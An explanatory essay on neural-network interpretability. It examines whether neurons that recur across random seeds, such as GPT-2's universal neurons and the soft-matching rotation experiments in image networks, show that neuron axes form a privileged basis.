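# What matching neurons across random seeds shows about privileged bases

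## Neurons, rotations and what a privileged basis is

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations, and each position in that list is a neuron. Before training, a random number generator sets the initial values of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that link one layer to the next. The generator starts from a number called the seed, which determines those initial weights and often also the order of the training data. Two networks that differ only in their seed share an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure, so they are the closest thing to independent copies of one network.

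Such copies sometimes contain what looks like the same neuron. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of the language model GPT-2 trained from five seeds. One neuron that recurred is active almost exactly when the preceding token (a word or piece of a word) contains a comma. If networks that started from unrelated random weights all develop a comma neuron, what does that show about neurons in general?

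A common answer is that the neuron axes are a privileged basis, meaning that they differ in kind from the other directions along which one could measure a layer's activity. Much interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks compute and how, relies on this assumption, because inspecting neurons one at a time makes little sense if they are an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Researchers use "privileged" in at least three senses, and whether the match supports this answer depends on which one is meant.

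### Activation vectors and their axes

For each input, a layer of n neurons produces n activations, which form a vector in n-dimensional space. A basis is a set of n directions that can be combined to make any such vector, and the vector's coordinates are the amounts of each direction needed. The native basis has one direction per neuron, so a vector's coordinates in it are the activations. Rotating the axes gives another basis, in which the same vector has different coordinates. For two neurons with activations a and b, a 45-degree rotation gives the coordinates (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, each of which combines both activations.

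A matrix O expresses such a rotation, and its inverse O⁻¹ reverses it. (Work in this area usually counts mirror images as rotations too.) A permutation matrix only reorders the neurons. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, note that permutation matrices are a subset of the orthogonal matrices, which also include rotations. A permutation is therefore the special case in which every axis lands on an axis.

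Rotating a network's activations preserves all the distances and angles between them. Two networks can therefore have exactly the same pattern of similarities between inputs and still have no neurons in common. Khosla and Williams criticize popular measures of similarity between networks, such as centered kernel alignment and Procrustes distance, on these grounds, because their scores don't change when one network's activations are rotated. Finding matching neurons requires comparing the networks coordinate by coordinate.

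The usual tool is the Pearson correlation. One feeds both networks the same inputs, records the activation vᵢ of neuron i in the first and vⱼ of neuron j in the second, and computes

ρ = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ),

where E is the average over inputs, μ a neuron's mean activation and σ its standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall in strict proportion, and 0 means no linear relation. If one neuron's activations on four inputs are 0, 0, 1 and 3 and the other's are 1, 1, 3 and 7, the correlation is 1, because the second is always twice the first plus one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 100 million tokens and searched, for every neuron, for its best partner among all the neurons of each other network. The correlation ignores a neuron's scale, and the search ignores its place in the list. Both allowances are needed, for a reason that the arithmetic of a single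 layer makes clear.

### A layer without special axes

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, begin with a network that has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Its hidden activation vector is W₁x. Rotate that vector by any O, so that it becomes OW₁x, and replace W₂ by W₂O⁻¹. The network then computes

W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x,

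which is the old output for every possible input. Suppose that W₁x is (1, 2) for one input and (0, 3) for another. A turn of 45 degrees makes these (−0.71, 2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12), and O⁻¹ brings back the original pairs exactly. Each hidden neuron now carries a different quantity, yet no test of the network's behaviour could detect the change.

Training need not create a preferred basis either. Gradient descent, the basic training rule, moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. If it starts from OW₁ and W₂O⁻¹ instead of W₁ and W₂, every update is rotated in the same way, and so is the final network. If the initial weights are drawn independently from one Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero, the rotated start is as likely as the unrotated one. Each seed then ends with its hidden axes in a random orientation, so the neurons of two seeds should match no better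 than random directions. The argument from matching neurons depends on a contrast with this case.

Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model, behave similarly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) imagine applying a random invertible matrix M to the embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow. The model still computes the same outputs, but the embedding's coordinates are entirely different, which is what they mean by a non-privileged basis.

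### What an elementwise nonlinearity changes

Most hidden layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The simplest common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take the same two inputs, with hidden values (1, 2) and (0, 3), and change the layer in various ways just before the ReLU acts:

| Change before the ReLU | First input, after the ReLU | Second input, after the ReLU | Can the next layer undo it? |
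|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (0, 3) | Nothing to undo |
| Swap the two neurons | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | Yes, by swapping back |
| Double the first neuron | (2, 2) | (0, 3) | Yes, by halving it |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | (0, 2.12) | (0, 2.12) | No |

The rotation makes the first coordinate negative for both inputs, and the ReLU sets it to zero, so two inputs that were distinguishable before the rotation now produce the same vector. No choice of W₂ or further layers can separate them again. Doubling a neuron is harmless because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c, but multiplying it by −1 is not, because the ReLU would then set to zero the values it used to keep.

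*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) contains a geometric picture of the same effect.

In that picture, K neurons divide the activation space into 2ᴷ regions according to which of them are positive. The ReLU leaves the all-positive region unchanged, flattens the mixed regions into fewer dimensions and maps the all-negative region to the origin. Rotating the axes changes which vectors share a region, and therefore which differences between vectors the ReLU preserves.

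Rotating a layer doesn't necessarily make it worse. In the unrotated layer, the ReLU maps the hidden values (2, −1) and (2, −2) to the same output, (2, 0). If the values are first rotated by 45 degrees, the outputs are (2.12, 0.71) and (2.83, 0), which remain distinct. The ReLU therefore makes the orientation of the axes matter, but it doesn't determine which orientation suits a task or whether only one does.

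*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which invertible matrices A, applied before a nonlinearity σ, have an equivalent matrix B that acts after it, so that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. For the ReLU, only a permutation combined with positive rescalings does, so a randomly chosen rotation fails to qualify with probability 1. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only a permutation qualifies. *Relative Representations* (2024) adds that for the GELU, the smooth relative of the ReLU that GPT-2 uses, every qualifying matrix likewise factors into a permutation and a diagonal matrix. A ReLU network therefore computes the same function after its neurons are shuffled and rescaled, provided the next layer's weights are adjusted to match, so a comparison of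 neurons has to search over their order and disregard their scale.

Godfrey and colleagues also prove that the matrices that pass through the ReLU are exactly those that map the positive neuron axes onto one another, so the symmetries alone determine the axes. They cautiously suggest that this might justify the practice of interpreting single neurons.

The theorem concerns all possible inputs, but a ReLU changes only negative values. Rotating the hidden vector (3, 1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and on data made up of such vectors the layer is effectively linear. Elhage and colleagues found that one of their toy networks, when given adjustable offsets, shifted all its neurons into the positive range, where the ReLU has no effect. An elementwise function in the architecture therefore doesn't establish how much the axes matter to a particular trained network,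 though Brown and colleagues did find that retraining the later layers could not repair a randomly rotated network.

### Three claims under one word

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls a basis privileged when something about the architecture, such as an activation function, makes its directions special. Elhage and colleagues add that this may encourage features to line up with the axes, but they are explicit that this may not happen. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a curve in an image, that the network represents as a direction.

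Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, keep only the architectural part, requiring the axes to be "architecturally distinguished" from arbitrary directions. That is a little narrow. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, counts any model property that induces a basis, and lists initialization, normalization and the optimizer as candidates alongside the activation function. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report privileged axes in the residual stream, where the architecture singles out none. So it seems best to call a basis privileged if the architecture or the training process treats it differently from its rotations.

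Feature alignment is a claim about what the network has learned. Under the strict definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature's direction lies along a single neuron axis. Alignment is partial if each feature involves only a few neurons. Checking for alignment requires one network and some knowledge of its features.

Convergence means that the same axes recur across independent training runs, up to reordering and rescaling. Khosla and Williams test this convergent basis hypothesis against an arbitrary basis hypothesis, in which networks learn similar subspaces but with arbitrarily rotated axes. They present the results as evidence for "privileged coordinate bases", and so treat recurrence as a sign of privilege. Brown and colleagues examine privilege and convergence separately and get a different answer for each.

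Convergence can be measured without defining what a feature is. Suppose a neuron responds to commas, French surnames and the word "seven", and another seed produces a neuron with the same odd mixture. The two would correlate almost perfectly and so count towards convergence, but they would be poor examples of feature alignment.

Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, is the main reason why privilege does not guarantee alignment. An n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, with some interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, that is, rarely present, because two of them seldom occur together and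 the nonlinearity can filter out weak interference. But n neurons provide only n axes, so a layer that represents many more than n features has to place some of them off the axes, however strongly the architecture favours alignment. Single neurons then respond to several unrelated things.

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues show this happening while the architecture stays fixed. They trained networks to squeeze ten features of unequal importance into five ReLU neurons and reconstruct them. Where each feature was present in about half the inputs or more, every neuron represented a single feature. At 20 to 50 percent, the three most important features kept neurons of their own and the next three shared two neurons between them. At 5 to 8 percent, eight features were spread over five neurons and no neuron belonged to just one. Since only the sparsity of the data changed, the same privileged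 basis went with full alignment in some networks and with none in others. (Each result describes the best of 1,000 trained networks, so an ordinary run may look less tidy.)

### From matching neurons to a privileged basis

Written out in full, the inference from the comma neuron to the special status of neuron axes has six steps.

1. Neurons match across seeds: for some neurons in one network, a neuron in another is active on the same inputs. Researchers disagree about what to make of the match rate, the share of neurons for which this holds, when it is low.
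2. The match is closer than arbitrary directions in the same networks would give. Two objections apply here. Shared data statistics might make many directions correlate, and a search through thousands of candidates will turn up some resemblance by luck.
3. Each run arrived at the matching neuron independently. Anything that the runs have in common at initialization, before they have learned anything, puts this in doubt.
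4. So the axes themselves recur, and the basis is at least partly convergent. The quarrel is over how many neurons must match before one can say this of a basis and not just of a few unusual neurons.
5. If the architecture and the training process treated all rotations of the layer alike, independent runs would end with randomly oriented axes, as in the linear network, and would match no better than arbitrary directions. This follows from the symmetry and is the least contested step.
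6. So something in the architecture or the training process treats the neuron axes differently, which is to say that the basis is privileged. What that something is remains in dispute, with the nonlinearity and the optimizer as the leading candidates.

These steps lead from recurrence to privilege. Using a low match rate as evidence against privilege requires the converse premise, that privileged axes would recur, and Brown and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. *Relative Representations* comes close to that premise when it offers the activation function's symmetries as an explanation for why networks with different initial weights develop similar structure. But the symmetries only identify which sets of weights compute the same function. Networks trained from two seeds may learn different functions that score equally well, and then no reordering or rescaling will turn one network's neurons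 into the other's.

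## The case that matching neurons show a privileged basis

Networks trained from different seeds usually reach similar accuracy. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues paired the neurons of one network with those of another to test whether such networks also learn the same features. Later researchers used this kind of pairing to argue that neuron axes are special, although Li and colleagues' own conclusion about the axes was rather negative.

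Li and colleagues trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet, an image-recognition network with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, on ImageNet photographs. The copies started from different random weights, and they classified between 58.65 and 58.84 percent of held-out images correctly. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position in an image, so Li and colleagues counted each filter as one neuron and pooled its activations over all positions and all held-out images. The first layer has 96 such neurons. Correlating each of them with every first-layer neuron in another copy gives a 96 by 96 table of correlations. Matching the neurons then requires choosing pairs from this table.

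### Pairing neurons one to one

The simplest rule pairs each neuron with its most correlated partner, even if several neurons share one. A stricter rule, one-to-one matching, uses each neuron exactly once and maximizes the sum of the paired correlations.

The two rules can give different matches. Suppose neuron A correlates at 0.9 with C and 0.8 with D, while neuron B correlates at 0.8 with C and 0.1 with D. Both correlate most with C. Pairing A with C leaves B with D, for a total of 1.0, whereas pairing A with D and B with C gives 1.6, so the one-to-one matching leaves out the most correlated pair, A and C. A layer of 96 neurons allows about 10¹⁵⁰ different matchings, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

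Li and colleagues found some nearly perfect pairs in the first layer, with correlations close to 1. The two matching rules gave most neurons in that layer the same partner. But the correlations fell to about 0.3 for the worst-matched neurons, which seem to represent features that only one network learned. The share of neurons that recurred therefore depends on the correlation threshold. It also depends on the layer, since the average correlation was highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth. The matches changed little when Li and colleagues replaced correlation with mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relations between two neurons. Seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

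When the one-to-one rule prevented a neuron from being paired with its best match, its assigned partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same subspace, or limited set of directions. If one network represents human faces with six filters and the other with five, one of the six has no counterpart and is paired with an almost unrelated filter. The researchers concluded that the networks share such subspaces but not the specific basis vectors within them.

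Two networks' neurons can fall well short of a complete one-to-one match without their axes being arbitrary. In the same study, Li and colleagues predicted the activity of neurons in one network from only a few neurons in another, and they took this as a sign that the networks' codes lie somewhere between single-neuron codes and slightly distributed ones. If the two sets of axes stood at random angles to each other, every neuron in one network would be a mixture of nearly all the neurons in the other, and a few would not be enough to predict it. However, the study did not measure how well the same networks would match if their axes were arbitrary.

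### Two hypotheses that agree about geometry

Khosla and Williams designed their experiment around that comparison. They sum up the convergent basis hypothesis as "tuning matters" and the arbitrary basis hypothesis as "geometry is all you need". Tuning means how a neuron's response depends on the input.

Both hypotheses allow two networks to represent the same images as similar. They differ only on whether the axes line up, so even strong evidence that two networks have similar geometry doesn't favor either one. Testing them requires changing the axes without changing the geometry, then checking whether the neurons match less well.

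The effect is visible in the first layer of an image network, where the network's own axes are plainly not a random choice. Khosla and Williams displayed the 64 first-layer filters of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, many of which are recognizable detectors of edges at particular angles. After they applied a random rotation, hardly any edge detectors remained. Each rotated filter is a weighted sum of all 64 originals. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is around 1/8 and no single edge dominates the sum.

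Filters in deeper layers are harder to inspect visually because they act on the outputs of other neurons, not on pixels. Khosla and Williams therefore needed a quantitative measure for those layers.

### The soft matching correlation

A one-to-one matching requires two layers of the same size, which rules out most comparisons between architectures. Khosla and Williams therefore let a neuron divide its match among several neurons in the other layer.

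Let xᵢ be the list of activations of neuron i in the first network over all test inputs, shifted to have mean zero and scaled to length 1, and let yⱼ be the same for neuron j in the second. The product xᵢᵀyⱼ is then their Pearson correlation. For layers of m and n neurons, the soft matching correlation is

s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ xᵢᵀyⱼ,

where X and Y collect the two networks' activations and Pᵢⱼ is the weight on the pair (i, j). No weight may be negative. The weights of each neuron in the first network must add up to 1/m, and those of each neuron in the second to 1/n. Every neuron in a layer therefore counts equally, including the ones that match nothing well.

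If the layers are the same size, the best P is a one-to-one matching, and s is the average correlation of the matched pairs. For layers of different sizes, Khosla and Williams give an example. Networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, and network Z has six, three identical to those of X and three identical to those of Y. Each neuron in X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6, so the rest must go to neurons with which it has no correlation. The score is 3 × 1/6 × 1, or 0.5, which is sensible for a network that matches half of Z. A rule that let any number of neurons match the same partner would give X and Z a perfect score of 1, and would tend to make any wide layer look similar to every other layer.

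### Rotating one network away from its own axes

The experiment compares this score before and after a rotation, and at points along the way:

1. Run the same images through two trained networks and record the activations of one layer in each, which gives X and Y.
2. Draw a rotation Q at random, with all rotations equally likely.
3. Apply a fraction of it to the first network, replacing X by XQᵅ. At α = 0 the activations stay on their native axes, and at α = 1 the rotation is complete.
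4. Search again for the best matching between the rotated neurons and those of the second network, and compute s(XQᵅ, Y).
5. Repeat for values of α between 0 and 1 and plot the score.

The fractional power Qᵅ is exp(α log Q), where exp and log are the matrix exponential and logarithm. A rotation in many dimensions turns separate planes, each by its own angle, and Qᵅ multiplies each angle by α. If Q turns a plane by 60 degrees, Q raised to the power 0.5 turns it by 30 degrees.

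In the extreme case, two identical networks have two uncorrelated neurons each. On the native axes, every neuron correlates perfectly with its partner, so the score is 1. Rotating one network's axes by 30 degrees lowers each neuron's correlation with its old partner to cos 30°, or 0.87, and rotating them by 60 degrees lowers it to 0.5. No other pairing does better, so the score falls to the same values.

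If the arbitrary basis hypothesis is true, the axes of the two networks are already randomly oriented relative to each other, so a further random rotation should make no difference on average, and the curve should be flat. A steady decline from α = 0 means that the native axes of one network were closer to those of the other than random axes would be. Step 4 repeats the search at every point, so the decline can't come from keeping pairs that the rotation has made obsolete.

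Khosla and Williams first compared copies of ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, trained from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In both an early and a late layer, the copies matched significantly better on their native axes than on random ones, and the score fell gradually as α rose. The late-layer result is more informative because researchers already knew that edge detectors appear in the first layers of most image networks.

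They then replaced one of the two networks with a VGG16, a convolutional network of a different design, and the score again declined with rotation. A third comparison, between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, gave the same result. The recurring axes are therefore not specific to one architecture or one set of labels. However, all the networks were convolutional image classifiers, so the three comparisons cover a fairly narrow range of models.

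Khosla and Williams measured the networks against an arbitrary correspondence, not the perfect one that Li and colleagues used, so the two results don't contradict each other. A score can be well below 1, meaning that many neurons lack a close counterpart, and still be higher than any random rotation of the same activations would give.

### From image networks to sensory cortex

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute. Some try to explain the tuning of individual brain cells, while others study only the geometry of a whole population's activity. Khosla and Williams also applied their measure to brain scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 images three times. They compared the scans with four image-recognition networks, two convolutional and two transformer-based.

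A standard method, which predicts each point in the brain from a weighted combination of all the network's neurons, ranked the four networks much the same in three visual pathways. By contrast, the soft matching score put the convolutional networks ahead of the transformers in the ventral pathway, which neuroscientists associate with object recognition, and all four networks fitted this pathway better than the other two. One would expect both results from networks trained to recognize objects. If single-neuron tuning were arbitrary, it's hard to see why a measure sensitive to it would find this structure when the standard method did not.

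In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues extended the work to several kinds of neural data from different brain systems and to deep convolutional networks trained on natural sensory stimuli, including sounds. They found consistent axes between individual people, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

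*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring procedure that differs a little from soft matching. For each neuron in the target system, the procedure finds the most strongly correlated neuron in the source system on one set of stimuli, then measures the pair's correlation on stimuli that weren't used to choose it. The separate stimuli matter because a search through hundreds of candidates will always find a few that correlate by luck, and those correlations shouldn't hold up on new stimuli.

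The same procedure can also include an upper limit. A random rotation shows how well arbitrary axes would do, but not how much better than the native axes any axes could do. For that, one lets an optimizer search for the rotation that raises the score the most. Fully arbitrary native axes would score like random ones, and fully shared axes would score like the optimized ones. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes of convolutional networks and of human perceptual cortex come much closer to the optimum than those of the 12 language models they tested themselves, which beat random rotations by a small but consistent margin. For vision and hearing, then, the claim goes beyond a barely detectable departure from chance. (Khosla is the first author of the study of vision and hearing and jointly supervised the one on language models, so the comparison is not an independent check.)

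The brain scans measure blood flow in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many nerve cells. Consistent axes across people could partly reflect where cells with similar tuning sit in the cortex, and a network layer has no real equivalent of that. Comparisons between artificial networks don't have this problem, and they are more direct evidence of what matching neurons show.

### Why some axes might be better than others

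Certain axes may recur because they are useful. Khosla and colleagues report that the native axes allow a stimulus to activate fewer neurons, reduce the wiring that later stages need, and improve generalization under biologically realistic constraints.

The first two benefits depend on the axes. For example, suppose four neurons respond to some input with (3, 0, 0, 0). A rotation can turn this into (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which has the same length and carries the same information. But four neurons are now active instead of one, and a later neuron that uses the value must connect to all four.

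Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tried to show by intervention that the axes matter to performance. They trained 180 networks of two convolutional designs to classify CIFAR-10 images. Each network also had a second objective, either to maximize or to minimize the soft matching between one of its layers and the same layer of a reference network. At every layer tested, the networks trained to maximize the matching classified images more accurately than those trained to minimize it (p < 10⁻⁴), and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that some axes work better than others once a nonlinear activation function breaks rotational symmetry.

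The lower accuracy in this experiment could come from distorted geometry rather than from the change in axes. Soft matching depends on both, so a network can lower its score by distorting the geometry of its activations. Pushing networks towards a randomly rotated copy of the reference layer would be a cleaner test, because the copy has the same geometry and differs only in its axes. If those networks also lost accuracy, it would be hard to attribute the loss to anything but the axes.

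### What a decline under rotation establishes

The whole case rests on the fact that rotations preserve distances, so the two networks still share the same geometry at α = 1 as they did before the rotation. If a score falls anyway, it must have depended on the position of the axes, which is the only thing the rotation changed.

The arbitrary basis hypothesis predicts a flat curve even if two networks trained on the same text organize it in similar ways. Similar organization alone therefore does not explain why the comma neuron recurred across seeds of GPT-2.

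How this result supports a privileged basis depends on what "privileged" means. De Varda and colleagues distinguish two senses, in which an axis is privileged because it recurs across independent systems or because it lines up with an interpretable feature. In the first sense, a falling curve between independent networks shows a privileged basis directly. If "privileged" means that the architecture or training process treats the native axes differently from their rotations, the argument needs another step. Khosla and Williams suggest that the ReLU may favour some bases over others because it acts along the coordinate axes. The rotation experiment doesn't test this explanation, since it would give the same falling curve whatever had aligned the axes.

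Proponents of this view make modest claims about individual neurons. Khosla and Williams write that networks converge on "similar (though obviously not identical) bases" and that the tuning of single neurons is preserved across networks more than chance would predict. They mention well-known examples of interpretable neurons, such as detectors of curves and of particular objects, but add that no one has been able to identify a meaning for most hidden neurons. This is partly why they want a measure that works without labels.

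The soft matching score also doesn't measure how many neurons match, because it is an average over a whole layer. If 10 neurons out of 100 find partners at a correlation of 0.95 and the other 90 at 0.2, the score is 0.275. A layer in which all 100 neurons match at 0.275 gets the same score, even though none of its pairs would be considered the same neuron. Both layers could show a clear decline under rotation, but in the first, the decline might come entirely from the 10 well-matched neurons, with the other 90 no better aligned than random directions.

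## The case that low match rates count against the neuron basis

The soft matching score averages over a whole layer. Another way to compare seeds is to count the neurons that have a close counterpart in networks trained from other seeds. This count is low in language models. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about one in 80 neurons in GPT-2 medium met their standard for recurrence. If neurons were the natural units of a network's computation, we would expect training to produce mostly the same ones every time.

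Gurnee and colleagues deliberately made the comparison easy by using models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. They assumed that a new seed is the smallest change one can make to a network, so the share of neurons that match across seeds should be a rough upper bound on the share that match after larger changes, such as a different model size or dataset.

### Why meaningful neurons ought to recur

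A low match rate counts against the neuron basis only if there is reason to expect meaningful neurons to recur across seeds. Gurnee and colleagues give two such reasons in the published version of their study.

One reason to expect neurons to match across seeds comes from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, in which the most important features get their own neurons. Largely the same features should be important in models trained on the same text, so these models should have dedicated neurons for the same features.

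The other argument concerns polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. If each network distributes unrelated features over its neurons roughly at random, two networks will rarely combine the same features in one neuron. Suppose there are 1,000 features and each network has 3,000 neurons. If every neuron represents one feature picked at random, the chance that a given neuron has a counterpart in the other network is 95 percent. If every neuron represents three features, there are about 166 million possible combinations, and the chance of an exact counterpart drops to about 1 in 55,000.

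On this reasoning, the match rate gives a rough estimate of how many neurons have a single meaning, which is partly why Gurnee and colleagues wanted to measure it. The estimate could be too high, because polysemantic neurons could also recur if training favors combining particular features. It could also be too low, since a feature that has its own neuron in one seed might be spread over several in another, and the meaningful neuron would then have no match.

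### Counting universal neurons in GPT-2

The main experiment used replications of GPT-2 in two sizes, each trained from five random seeds, labelled a to e. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward neurons (36,864 in total), and GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 (98,304 in total). The GELU acts on each of these neurons separately.

Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large, varied text dataset. They correlated every neuron in model a with every neuron in each of the other four, regardless of layer. For GPT-2 medium, this makes nearly 39 billion pairs. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they computed the correlations from running sums.

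To allow for lucky matches among so many candidates, Gurnee and colleagues ran a second search, through random mixtures of neurons, and subtracted its result. The excess correlation of neuron i is

ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ [ maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxₖ ρ̄ᵢₖ ].

The parts of the formula are:

- M is the set of other models, so |M| is 4, and the sum runs over each model m in the set.
- maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ is the highest correlation between neuron i and any neuron j in model m.
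- maxₖ ρ̄ᵢₖ is the highest correlation between neuron i and any random mixture k in model m. To make the mixtures, one multiplies the activations of each layer by a square matrix of random Gaussian numbers. Each mixture is therefore a weighted sum of all the neurons in one layer, and there are as many mixtures as neurons.

Such a matrix is only approximately a rotation, so it may not be a fair baseline. It serves the same purpose as the random rotations of Khosla and Williams, since ϱᵢ would be near zero if the neuron axes were arbitrary.

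Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. For example, a neuron's best correlations in the four other models might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8. If the random mixtures average 0.2, the neuron's excess is 0.6 and it counts as universal. A neuron that averages 0.65 against a baseline of 0.25 has an excess of 0.4 and does not count, although 0.65 is a fair resemblance.

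They also applied the test to Pythia-160M, a model from another family:

| Model | Neurons | Share that is universal | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,253 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |

(The count of 1,253 for GPT-2 medium actually works out at 1.27 percent. The preprint and the published version both give 1,253 and 1.23 percent, and the difference is too small to affect any argument.)

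GPT-2 small has the highest share of universal neurons of the three models, and even has more of them in total than GPT-2 medium, which is much larger. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons might become rarer as models grow, but they leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. The training text can't fully explain the differences either, because both GPT-2 models were trained on the same dataset. The largest of the three models has only 410 million parameters, so there is little basis for guessing the share in a modern language model.

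### How much depends on the threshold

Gurnee and colleagues admit that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. A follow-up study shows how much the choice matters. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied three thresholds to five seeds of GPT-2 small, at checkpoints a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training:

| Training steps | Share above 0.4 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.6 |
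|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubles the share, and raising it to 0.6 more than halves it. So the exact figure means little, but universal neurons are a small minority at all three thresholds. (The 5.71 percent isn't directly comparable with the 4.16 percent in the original study. Nandan and colleagues used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million, and they scored model a against each other model separately, so a neuron could be universal relative to one seed and not another.)

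Neurons below the threshold may still share features with their partners. If two neurons each respond to three unrelated features of equal strength, their correlation is 1/3 when they share one feature and 2/3 when they share two. Subtracting a baseline of 0.2 leaves even the higher correlation at about 0.47, below the 0.5 threshold. A match rate therefore counts neurons that share two of their three features as failures, along with neurons that have no counterpart at all.

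The table is also evidence against the objection that seeds might agree on more neurons with longer training. At the 0.5 threshold, the share of universal neurons rose by 0.82 percentage points between the first two checkpoints but by only 0.15 between the second and third. Most universal neurons seem to form early and stay universal. Nandan and colleagues report that over 80 percent of neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The figure was lowest in the early middle layers and over 90 percent in the last two layers. On these numbers, more training would be unlikely to make most neurons universal.

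### Whether a different seed would have matched better

A neuron might also lack a partner because the other network happened to develop differently. If so, comparing more seeds would help find one. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues found each neuron's best partner in each of the other four models and compared the highest of the four correlations with the lowest. The average difference was only 0.049 across all the neurons of GPT-2 medium and 0.105 among the universal ones.

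The 0.049 is not very surprising, because most neurons match poorly everywhere and the best of nearly 100,000 poor candidates should be about equally poor in every model. The figure for universal neurons is more informative. It means a neuron with a close partner in one seed usually has almost as close a partner in all the others, so recurrence seems to be a stable property of particular neurons. The other neurons would probably not have close partners in a sixth or seventh seed either.

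Gurnee and colleagues also found that a neuron's best partner tended to be at a similar depth to the neuron itself, even though they searched the whole network. They included all neurons in this calculation, not only the universal ones. Even the weaker matches therefore follow the structure of the network, which would not happen by chance. However, broadly similar activity in layers at the same depth would be enough to produce this pattern.

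### How universal neurons differ from the rest

If only a few neurons are natural units, they should differ from the others in more than their match rate. Gurnee and colleagues examined the distribution of each neuron's pre-activation, the value that enters the GELU. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from extreme values. A Gaussian distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. A neuron with a value of −1 on 99 tokens out of 100 and 10 on the other has a skew of almost 10 and a kurtosis of 98.

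Universal neurons had very high skew and kurtosis, as one would expect of neurons that respond only to one specific feature. The typical non-universal neuron had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3. Universal neurons were also active on fewer tokens than other neurons in the same layer. They tended to have larger weights, which suggests that they are important, because training penalized large weights.

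Most neurons' activations look Gaussian, which may be better evidence against the neuron basis than the match rate. A weighted sum of many independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian distribution, so a random direction through a space of many features should look Gaussian too. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a neuron that tracked a single, continuously varying property could have the same distribution.

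To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test sorts tokens by a yes-or-no property, such as whether the token contains a digit. Its score is the share of the variance in the neuron's activations v that the property removes:

1 − [(1 − β)σ²(v | no) + βσ²(v | yes)] / σ²(v),

where β is the share of tokens with the property and σ² is the variance. Suppose that a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 4. A property that only the last token has explains them completely and scores 1. A property that the last two tokens share scores 1/3.

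Most of the universal neurons they examined had a clear interpretation and belonged to one of a few families:

- Unigram neurons, the most common family, respond to a particular word or part of a word. They are mostly in the first two layers. Some respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. There are universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one. The comma neuron is an example. They are most common in layers 4 to 6, counting from 0.
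- Position neurons depend on how far into the text a token is, whatever the token. They are concentrated in the first three layers.
- Syntax neurons respond to grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and occur throughout the network.
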